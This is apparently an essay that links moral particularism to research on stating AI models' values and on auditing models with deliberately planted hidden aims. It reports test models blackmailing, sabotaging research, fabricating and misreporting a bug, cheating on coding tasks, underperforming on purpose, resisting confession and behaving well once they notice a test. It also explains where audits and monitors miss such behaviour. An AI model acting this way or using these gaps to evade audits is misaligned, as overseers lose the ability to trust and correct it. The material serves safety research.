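Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in their 2000 essay *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They point out that moral verdicts closely follow the facts. If we hear that someone broke a promise, we judge the act wrong. If we then learn that breaking it saved a life, we judge it right, and if we learn that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again.

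People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones, often agreeing with one another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that this would be impossible if wrong acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up. Some particularists hold that the acts a moral word covers share no natural feature, a claim philosophers call shapelessness. According to *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), Jackson, Pettit and Smith objected that words apply to things because of how the things are.

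McDowell had already considered the pupil who learns from a few examples and then handles new cases correctly. He argued that this is only harder to explain if we say the pupil must have worked out a universal formula, because getting from a few examples to a formula would require a leap of divination. He preferred to say that, given a shared human nature and way of life, a few examples can sharpen the pupil's sense of which situations are alike.

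That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the pupil has a formula in mind, but it doesn't show that the pupil's later judgements follow no pattern. The digit reader never guessed a formula either, yet its weights determine every answer it gives. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that, for a network, there is a pattern to state.

The pattern may not amount to a principle, partly because of its length. Most philosophers on both sides accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way, which guarantees that some true generalisation links the moral facts to the rest. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they generally agree that a vast list of alternatives is not a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. A file of weights has the same defects. In Richard Holton's version of particularism, every moral truth has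 a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. A finite set would be enough for a network that accepts only finitely many inputs, although it might be far too long to read.

The other difficulty is vocabulary. Nobody may be able to say what cruel acts have in common without using words like "cruel", just as an 8 is easy to describe in terms of loops but not dot by dot. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that this apparent shapelessness of moral words has general causes that aren't specific to morality. A principle can use moral words, but "don't be cruel" is short partly because it leaves whoever applies it to decide which acts are cruel.

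McDowell's doubts also concern what morality requires, whereas a developer wants to know what a model will do. Even if morality follows no pattern that anyone can state, a model's verdicts could, and stating that pattern would be useful even where the verdicts were wrong.

Particularists do find some use for principles. *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* explains that, for Dancy, a principle that emerges from particular cases can be a "reminder" of the kind of importance a property can have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles on this view as at best "crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. This is close to Oakeshott's view of the cookery book.

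### Networks that judge moral cases

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who used neural networks as a model of the mind, described in the 1990s how a moral skill might exist without rules. On his account, a child who meets many examples of sharing, teasing and lying learns to represent similar acts with similar patterns of neural activity, so that typical cases form clusters. The child then judges a new act by finding the nearest cluster. Two people might disagree about a parent who reads a teenager's diary because one places the act near spying and the other places it near protecting a child.

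Churchland's account explains how moral knowledge could be stored without anyone having written it down, but not why writing it down would be impossible. Someone could list the typical cases and add the rule "treat a new case like the one it most resembles". The hard part would be stating what makes two cases similar. McDowell attributed that similarity to our shared human sense of likeness.

Marcello Guarini tested the idea on a small scale in 2006. He trained networks to classify cases of one person killing another or allowing another to die as acceptable or unacceptable, using short descriptions that included details such as the motive and the consequences. He gave the networks no principles, and they learned to classify both the training cases and new ones. Guarini concluded that people might classify some cases without consulting principles, but he thought principles best explained how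 people revise their verdicts after comparing cases.

His networks learned without principles, but this supports the particularists less than it might seem to, because it is little evidence of whether someone could have extracted principles afterwards. The cases combined a small stock of acts, motives and consequences, so someone could have tabulated the networks' verdicts and looked for rules in the table.

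### Compressing choices into a constitution

Language models learn much of their behavior from preference data. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and developers train the model to produce answers like the chosen ones. The data record each choice but not the reason for it. Since 2022, developers have also used constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, the constitution. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead start from the choices and look for a constitution that would lead a model to make the same ones.

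Their method shows a language model one pair of answers at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and asks for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It then groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one at random from each group. Next, a model identifies which answer in every pair each remaining principle favours, or whether the principle is not relevant. The method discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs or that do not help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and the top few form the constitution. To test the constitution, Findeis and colleagues give it to a language model, the judge, and count how often its choices match the annotators'.

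One difficulty is that the judge already has preferences. On 648 pairs of answers that people had compared, it did about as well without a constitution as with one, so the score was almost no evidence about the principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in the data. With a constitution derived from half of the reversed data, the judge agreed with 61 per cent of the choices in the other half, compared with 34 per cent without one. The principles clearly carried information about the data, since they made the judge choose against its own preferences. But guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and in a smaller version of the test, the older model GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions that helped GPT-4o.

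The method has helped reveal preferences that nobody meant to teach. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched people's choices in 57.1 per cent of the cases it applied to. In the set of 648 pairs, a preference for numbered lists matched 73.4 per cent of the choices it applied to, though it applied to only about one pair in eight. Annotators probably did not choose answers because they were too long. Findeis and colleagues stress that the principles correlate with the choices but may not be the annotators' reasons, that several constitutions may fit equally well, and that any short one simplifies how people decide.

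No constitution could reproduce every choice, because people aren't consistent. If someone prefers answer A 75 per cent of the time, even a perfect description of their taste will predict only 75 per cent of their choices. Training a model on such choices is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers the worse possibility that, on difficult or value-laden questions, annotators have no settled preference or are responding to the wording or order of the answers. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, and that they react differently to a 90 per cent survival rate and a 10 per cent death rate, which are the same thing. If annotators' choices are made this way, a principle extracted from them would state a value that nobody holds.

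### Who applies the principles?

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles does not specify how to combine them into a decision. Suppose two answers to a question about headaches differ in length, and three principles in the constitution apply. "Prefer detail" favours the longer answer, while "prefer directness" and "prefer brevity" favour the shorter one. A majority vote picks the shorter answer. If the principle with the best record on past choices overrides the others, and that principle is "prefer detail", the longer answer wins. A language model that reads the list combines the principles in some way of its own.

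They tried several ways of combining the same principles on three collections of choices, with six language models. They also tested a refined procedure that discards weak principles early and rewrites middling ones after checking where they succeed and fail. The table shows the average percentage of new choices that each method reproduced.

| How the principles are combined | Original principles | Refined principles |
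|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| The applicable principle with the best record decides | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Many small decision trees together | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| One decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote made the same choice only 73.4 per cent of the time, so the wording left much open to interpretation. Refining the principles raised this to 78.4 per cent and nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy. A single decision tree does badly partly because it needs a great many leaves to count votes, as the tree for the unit with eleven inputs did.

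Refinement narrowed the gap, but a language model still decided which answer each principle favoured, even in the majority vote. Different models applied the same principle somewhat differently. When two models applied the same refined principle to the same pair of answers and both considered it relevant, they agreed on the better answer 73.0 per cent of the time. With the original principles, two models agreed 72.2 per cent of the time, while one model that repeated its own judgements agreed with itself 80.5 per cent of the time.

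This fits McDowell's remark that a written version of a moral outlook depends on a hearer who has already caught on. Language models can be that sort of hearer because they have absorbed a great deal of human writing, so judgement that the models supply is credited to the constitution. The result is weaker evidence for his claim that no code could be adequate, because a score of about 65 per cent could also reflect inconsistent annotators or badly chosen principles. Spangher and colleagues' finding that a trained network outperformed 144 written criteria is better evidence that criteria miss something, because both were predicting the same judgements.

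### Stated values and actual choices

A simpler way to get a list of a model's values is to ask the model. In 2025 Shen, Clark and Mitra tested how well the answers match what models choose. They asked models how strongly they held each of 56 values in settings that paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 social topics. For each value and setting, the models then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it, with about 14,800 actions in all. The stated values often didn't match the chosen actions, and the rate of mismatch varied by model and setting.

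In the same year, Chiu and colleagues gave models dilemmas in which values conflicted and ranked each model's values using only its choices, by how often it favoured each value. The rankings helped predict risky behaviour on a separate test. But the models were still answering written questions, and a model that acts over many steps with real tools may behave differently.

A model may also defend a choice that goes against its preferences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. The researchers then asked again, but wrote the beginning of its reply so that it chose the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases. When the prewritten beginning contained a factual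 error or an implausible claim about someone else's preference, the model argued for the mistake in only 3 per cent of cases.

The set-up resembles the conjuring trick in which people defended choosing a face they had rejected. The model's stated reasons were likewise poor evidence of its preference, but its activations did reflect a conflict between that preference and the forced choice. The Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes a model to produce, showed "BUT" far more strongly after these forced choices than after the model's preferred ones.

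A model's choices can also be misleading evidence of its values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in some of Anthropic's tests partly because it noticed that they were tests. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the same may have been true when it declined to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. If so, someone inferring its values from that test would have given its refusal too much weight.

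### Training a model to state principles

In all of this work, researchers start with a model's behavior and look for a statement of its values. Anthropic has also run experiments in the opposite direction, training a model to state principles and then checking whether its behavior changes.

Gurnee and colleagues call their version counterfactual reflection training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks and stopped it at a random point in each. Sometimes it had already done something undesirable or was in a position to. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good answer, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had it write a few paragraphs applying the relevant ones to the task. They then trained the model to write those paragraphs without seeing the principles. They trained it only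 on these paragraphs, so the training did not directly reward better behaviour on the tasks.

Neither test asked the model to reflect. In one, the model had to summarise its progress after a transcript in which an agent failed to find a software bug, created one and claimed to have discovered it. Another model scored the summaries from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other test, the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win more fees. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

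After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more strongly in the Jacobian lens before the model wrote anything. Erasing 176 such word directions raised the dishonesty score from 0.07 back to 0.22 and left the untrained model at 0.25, so those directions accounted for most of the improvement. On the deception test, erasing 63 directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement on that test must have come from something else.

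This is closer to McDowell's account of a moral outlook than to following a code. Haiku already had a concept of honesty and could write the reflections when given the principles. The training seems to have made honesty stand out in situations where other concerns, such as finishing the task, had been more prominent.

### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training a model on good actions alone with training it on good actions and the reasons for them. Their tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22 per cent of the time on average. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in similar situations, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

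They then produced new transcripts by temporarily adding instructions, for example to be honest or to respect established rules. The assistant behaved well in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new ones it more often discussed its values and explained its decision. These explanations were in the text a user would see, not in the model's private reasoning. Training on the best of the new sets cut the rate to about 3 per cent. The result held when several of the sets had the same number of transcripts, so the improvement did not come just from having more data.

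Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice was even more efficient, though these were much less like the tests. About 3 million word pieces of these conversations improved the model as much as 85 million word pieces of the closer imitations. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the replies in other ways too, so it is not certain that the reasons themselves made the difference.

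Oakeshott might have expected a code to be of little use to someone who lacked the practice it summarised. But Claude had already learned from a vast amount of writing about how people treat one another, so written principles did not have to teach it the practice. A paragraph about honesty might therefore be far more useful to Claude than to a network trained only on handwritten digits.

### Is a value easier to state after this training?

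In another part of the study, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution before any training in conversation. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to give answers closer to it on open questions about their values, and to blackmail less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were partly absorbing the document and not only memorising it. However, the models had seen different amounts and mixtures of documents, and more documents could have improved recall and conduct separately. Later training also improved recall without improving the answers to open questions.

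The models also described themselves differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think". The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, and even when training included good answers about the model's values. So a model can learn to state Claude's values without fully treating them as its own.

Teaching a value through reasons makes the model better at reciting the value. It may also make the model's account of its conduct more accurate, as the link between recall and blackmail suggests. But recitation is weak evidence of accuracy because the training rewards it directly. A model that learned the sentence "I don't deceive people" will produce it whether or not it deceives people. Atkinson and colleagues' result is more informative because their model came to report preferences that it had learned only from choices, without being taught the words for them.

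A fair test would compare two models that behave equally well, one trained only on good actions and the other on good actions with reasons. Each would write down its principles, and a third model would use them to predict what each of the two does in new situations, including ones where it behaves badly. If the predictions were better for the model trained with reasons, that training would have made its values easier to state. Neither Anthropic study reports such a comparison.

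## Audits of models whose hidden aims are known

Only someone who already knows a model's hidden aim can judge whether an investigator's report of it is right, and nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary model. Researchers therefore train a habit or an aim into a model, then ask an investigator who doesn't know what it is to find it. Reber had the same advantage with his artificial grammars, because he knew the rules his students were learning. Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

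### The aim behind the chocolate

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early exercise in 2025. Language models often learn from a reward model, a program that scores their answers in place of human judges, and a reward model can have odd preferences. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Marks's team invented an academic paper, supposedly from Oxford, listing 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate in them, but others could do harm, such as disliking answers that send the user to a doctor. The team added documents about the paper to a language model's training text, then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and hide that it was doing so.

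The chocolate was only a symptom. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting the known errors of reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams did so. However, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the tools that succeeded in earlier experiments did so by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. If an unwanted aim arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

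People who have played an auditing game know its answer and can't play it again, so researchers began to use AI agents as auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues released a much larger set of test cases in February 2026. They planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B and made four versions of each, for a total of 56 models. The behaviours included flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

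Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about invented tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had behaved that way. During the audits, every model's instructions identified it as PRISM-4. After the initial training, many models confessed when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers trained all of them to resist confessing. The milder version of this resistance training used only examples of evasive answers. The tougher version also penalised the original confessions.

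The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit, and the researchers added one tool at a time to see how much each helped. The agent ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

Some of the tools were white-box, meaning they read or changed the model's activations, while the black-box tools used only its inputs and outputs. Three of the black-box tools were ways to take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the agent drops the chat format and the model continues a piece of raw text. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it.

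| What the agent had in addition to chat | Audits that succeeded (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used by the agent alone | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0 |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

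The three tricks helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts, tried them all and gave the agent the results. On its own, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the audits where it was available. When the agent could use prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On these models, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models with the tougher training, the tools lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points.

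Sheshadri and colleagues call the main problem a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool could produce good evidence and the agent would still not reach the right answer. One model passed off hard-coded answers to impossible programming problems as real solutions. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them.

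White-box tools sometimes helped. The agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. But it found the bias in 15 when it used text completion with a helper. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

### Are behaviours learned from examples harder to state?

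The models that learned from demonstrations were harder to audit. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent of audits of the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations. This seems to support Polanyi and Oakeshott, because learning a behaviour from examples, unlike learning it from a description, does not supply a statement of it.

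However, the two groups also differed in their training against confession. Among models with the milder version of that training, audited by an agent that could only chat, the success rates were much closer, at 40.2 per cent for documents and 33.5 per cent for demonstrations. The large advantage came from text completion with a helper, which succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits of models that had learned from documents. With that tool, a model continues raw text, and these models had trained on 40,000 pieces of raw text describing the behaviour. They may have been reproducing those texts rather than working out a description from their own conduct.

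The comparison is also uneven because the document group had far more training examples. Both groups saw some demonstrations during the training against confession, so neither learned purely from documents. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, also point out that AuditBench did not ensure that its different versions showed a behaviour equally strongly, and a stronger behaviour is easier to notice.

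Szablewski and colleagues taught small models three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters, and adjusted the training until different methods produced each habit about equally often. They then tried to detect the habits with four white-box tools. Ease of detection still varied widely with the training method, but the ranking of the methods was largely inconsistent from habit to habit. In one family, the models that had learned from documents revealed their habit in ordinary answers, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

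I think AuditBench shows that a description of a behaviour is easier to recover if the model has read one, but it is weak evidence that a behaviour learned from examples is hard to describe. Atkinson and colleagues' largest model learned its preferences only from choices and could eventually report them, and in 2026 researchers found a way to get such reports from many other models.

### Adapters that make a model report its habits

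In *Introspection Adapters*, the researchers made several hundred copies of one model and planted a known habit in each, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one small add-on, the adapter, so that each copy would describe its own habit when the adapter was attached. Further training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. Guo and colleagues had trained models to explain individual answers, whereas an adapter makes a model report its habits, including kinds the adapter was not trained on.

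With an adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 per cent of audits, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in that study. Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0 per cent for text completion with a helper, so the adapter is probably about as good as the best prompting tool. But it found things that other methods had missed. The researchers had trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in code and to behave normally otherwise. The adapter exposed seven of them at least once, although none of its training involved coded messages.

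The researchers also attached the adapter to a copy of the chocolate model rebuilt on Llama. With the adapter, the model named 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with 2 without it. One of the 16 was a preference nobody had directly trained the model to act on. But in its answers to 100 questions, the model never said that it was trying to please reward models, which was the aim behind all the preferences.

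The reports also include many false alarms. When the researchers attached the adapter to a model without a planted habit, it tended to report habits from the adapter's own training set. They also tested it on two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately, and 33.0 per cent of its reports mentioned underperforming. On AuditBench models, which do not deliberately underperform, 15.8 per cent did. That difference is useful with many reports, but a single report is only a lead to follow up.

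The adapter was also much better at reporting behaviours that a model acquired after the adapter was trained. For two AuditBench behaviours, it reported correctly 22 to 26 per cent of the time when researchers added the behaviour afterwards, but only 8 to 10 per cent of the time when the original model already had it. A developer auditing a finished model would mostly care about what the original model already learned.

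Some of these reports required very little extra training. In a smaller model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. So the model probably already had the information in a form close to words.

### Reading the aim from the activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English passages, on a version of the chocolate model built from Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained the autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents, but it began as a copy of the model under audit, so it inherited whatever that model had learned from those documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game.

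The auditor succeeded only if it established that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the text the autoencoder produced for the reply and found a phrase like "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the hidden aim.

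This is a real improvement, since the auditor had no documents to find, but it still lost at least five games out of six. The result also depended on which layer of the network the researchers examined. When they trained an autoencoder on a layer two thirds of the way through, its texts often mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. If the auditor could search the part of the training data that held the invented documents, it usually found them almost at once, and the autoencoder didn't help any further.

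The autoencoder sometimes revealed the aim but did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. The adapter listed many habits but missed the aim. The two experiments used different models and scoring methods, so they don't establish that each tool is better at finding one kind of thing, but an audit that used only one of them could easily have been incomplete.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

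A model recently trained on thousands of examples about cats may be unusual in ways that a naturally cat-loving model is not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with 33 models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran random web text through each model from before and after the training that planted a behaviour, and averaged the difference between the activations on the first five word pieces. The difference indicated the subject of the planted behaviour, even though the text was unrelated to it. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model told one about cat coffee.

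An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. This is probably because all the training examples shared one subject, so the training pushed the activations towards that subject whatever the input. Ordinary training covers thousands of subjects, so it should leave no such trace. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the training, and many real models have no natural copy to compare.

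Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace. Szablewski and colleagues found that this worked much less reliably. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, mixing made the habit harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

Two other changes had larger effects. The researchers worked the habit into the data for one stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a model might pick up a habit by accident. Habits introduced this way were often among the hardest to find. They also trained a model of a different design on the answers of a model that already had the habit. The activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3 per cent of attempts on models trained on another model's answers, compared with 41.1 per cent on the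 first kind. The models had only about a billion weights each, so larger ones may behave differently, but the results suggest that many earlier audits were too easy.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also make the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that planting sometimes damages the model's other abilities. Two of Szablewski's models stated false facts about baking equally often, in about 71 per cent of tests, but one repeated itself when asked an ordinary question and the other answered normally. The logit lens, which translates activations into likely words, found more words about baking in the model that answered normally. Across 19 of Szablewski's models, success with the logit lens correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test.

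Wang and colleagues then planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Models that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more of the racial bias, while models that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less of a bias about women's diagnoses. These are correlations, so the loss of knowledge or ability may not have caused the differences. But they make it hard to correct for artificial training by assuming that real audits will be somewhat harder.

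### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues planted no behaviours in the models for their prompt-editing study, published in August 2026. An AI investigator picked out surprising behaviour in a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts and tested 5 to 15 edits for each case, at a cost of a dollar or two. In one case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the request caused a model to turn a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the investigator changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

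In these experiments the right answer is known even though nobody planted the behaviour, because researchers can count how often it occurs with and without the edit. Tools that read activations had helped in audits of planted behaviour but did not help here. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference lies in what an auditor can look for. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, the word may show up in its activations although it appears nowhere in the conversation, which is suspicious. With the comedy, the cause was in the prompt, so nothing in the activations stood out as foreign.

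These tools may also be less useful as sources of ideas than they seemed. Karvonen and colleagues looked at the four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

The study is narrower than an audit because it explains why a model gave a particular response, not what the model is generally disposed to do. Tools that failed here might therefore still reveal a natural disposition. The study also has to start from a response that looks odd, so it would miss any behaviour that none of the prompts triggered.

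### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit can establish that a disposition is present. The best evidence is behaviour that recurs and changes when someone alters its suspected cause. A confession is not enough, as the adapter's false alarms and the honesty steering showed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic ran on its own auditing methods in January 2026. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless models for comparison. Bowman, who does a similar job in the company's real audits, had two hours to review the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations, and identified all five models correctly.

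Working alone, the automated auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. All five models misbehaved in minor ways more often than Anthropic's released models did, which made the saboteurs harder to identify from the averages.

An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose that 50 models out of 100 have a hidden behaviour, and that an audit finds 58 per cent of them, the best rate for a prompting tool on AuditBench, with no false alarms. It would catch 29 models and pass the other 71, of which 21, or about 30 per cent, would still have a hidden behaviour. At the 22.2 per cent rate for the hardest group, the figure would be about 44 per cent. Even these figures assume that real dispositions are as easy to find as planted ones and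 that the auditor gets ten guesses.

Some behaviour may also be too rare to find. If a model misbehaved in one conversation in 100,000, an audit of 2,100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. Auditors improve the odds by inventing situations that seem likely to provoke trouble, but then the result depends on which situations they think of. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had AI auditors test whether coding models would cheat on impossible tasks, and scored the cheating from 1 to 10. Scores for the same models changed with the material the auditor received. When it had a real software project to draw on, one average fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When it had examples of the model's behaviour on a related test, another rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of the related test was enough to produce most of that rise.

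A model may also behave well because it recognises the audit. Anthropic's autoencoder texts showed signs of this in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although Claude never said it suspected a test, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these signs became rarer, or at least no more common, when they made the tests more realistic, which suggests that the texts pick up something real. They warn that the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteur models to hide or to notice when they were being tested, and they list both as ways to make the next trial harder.
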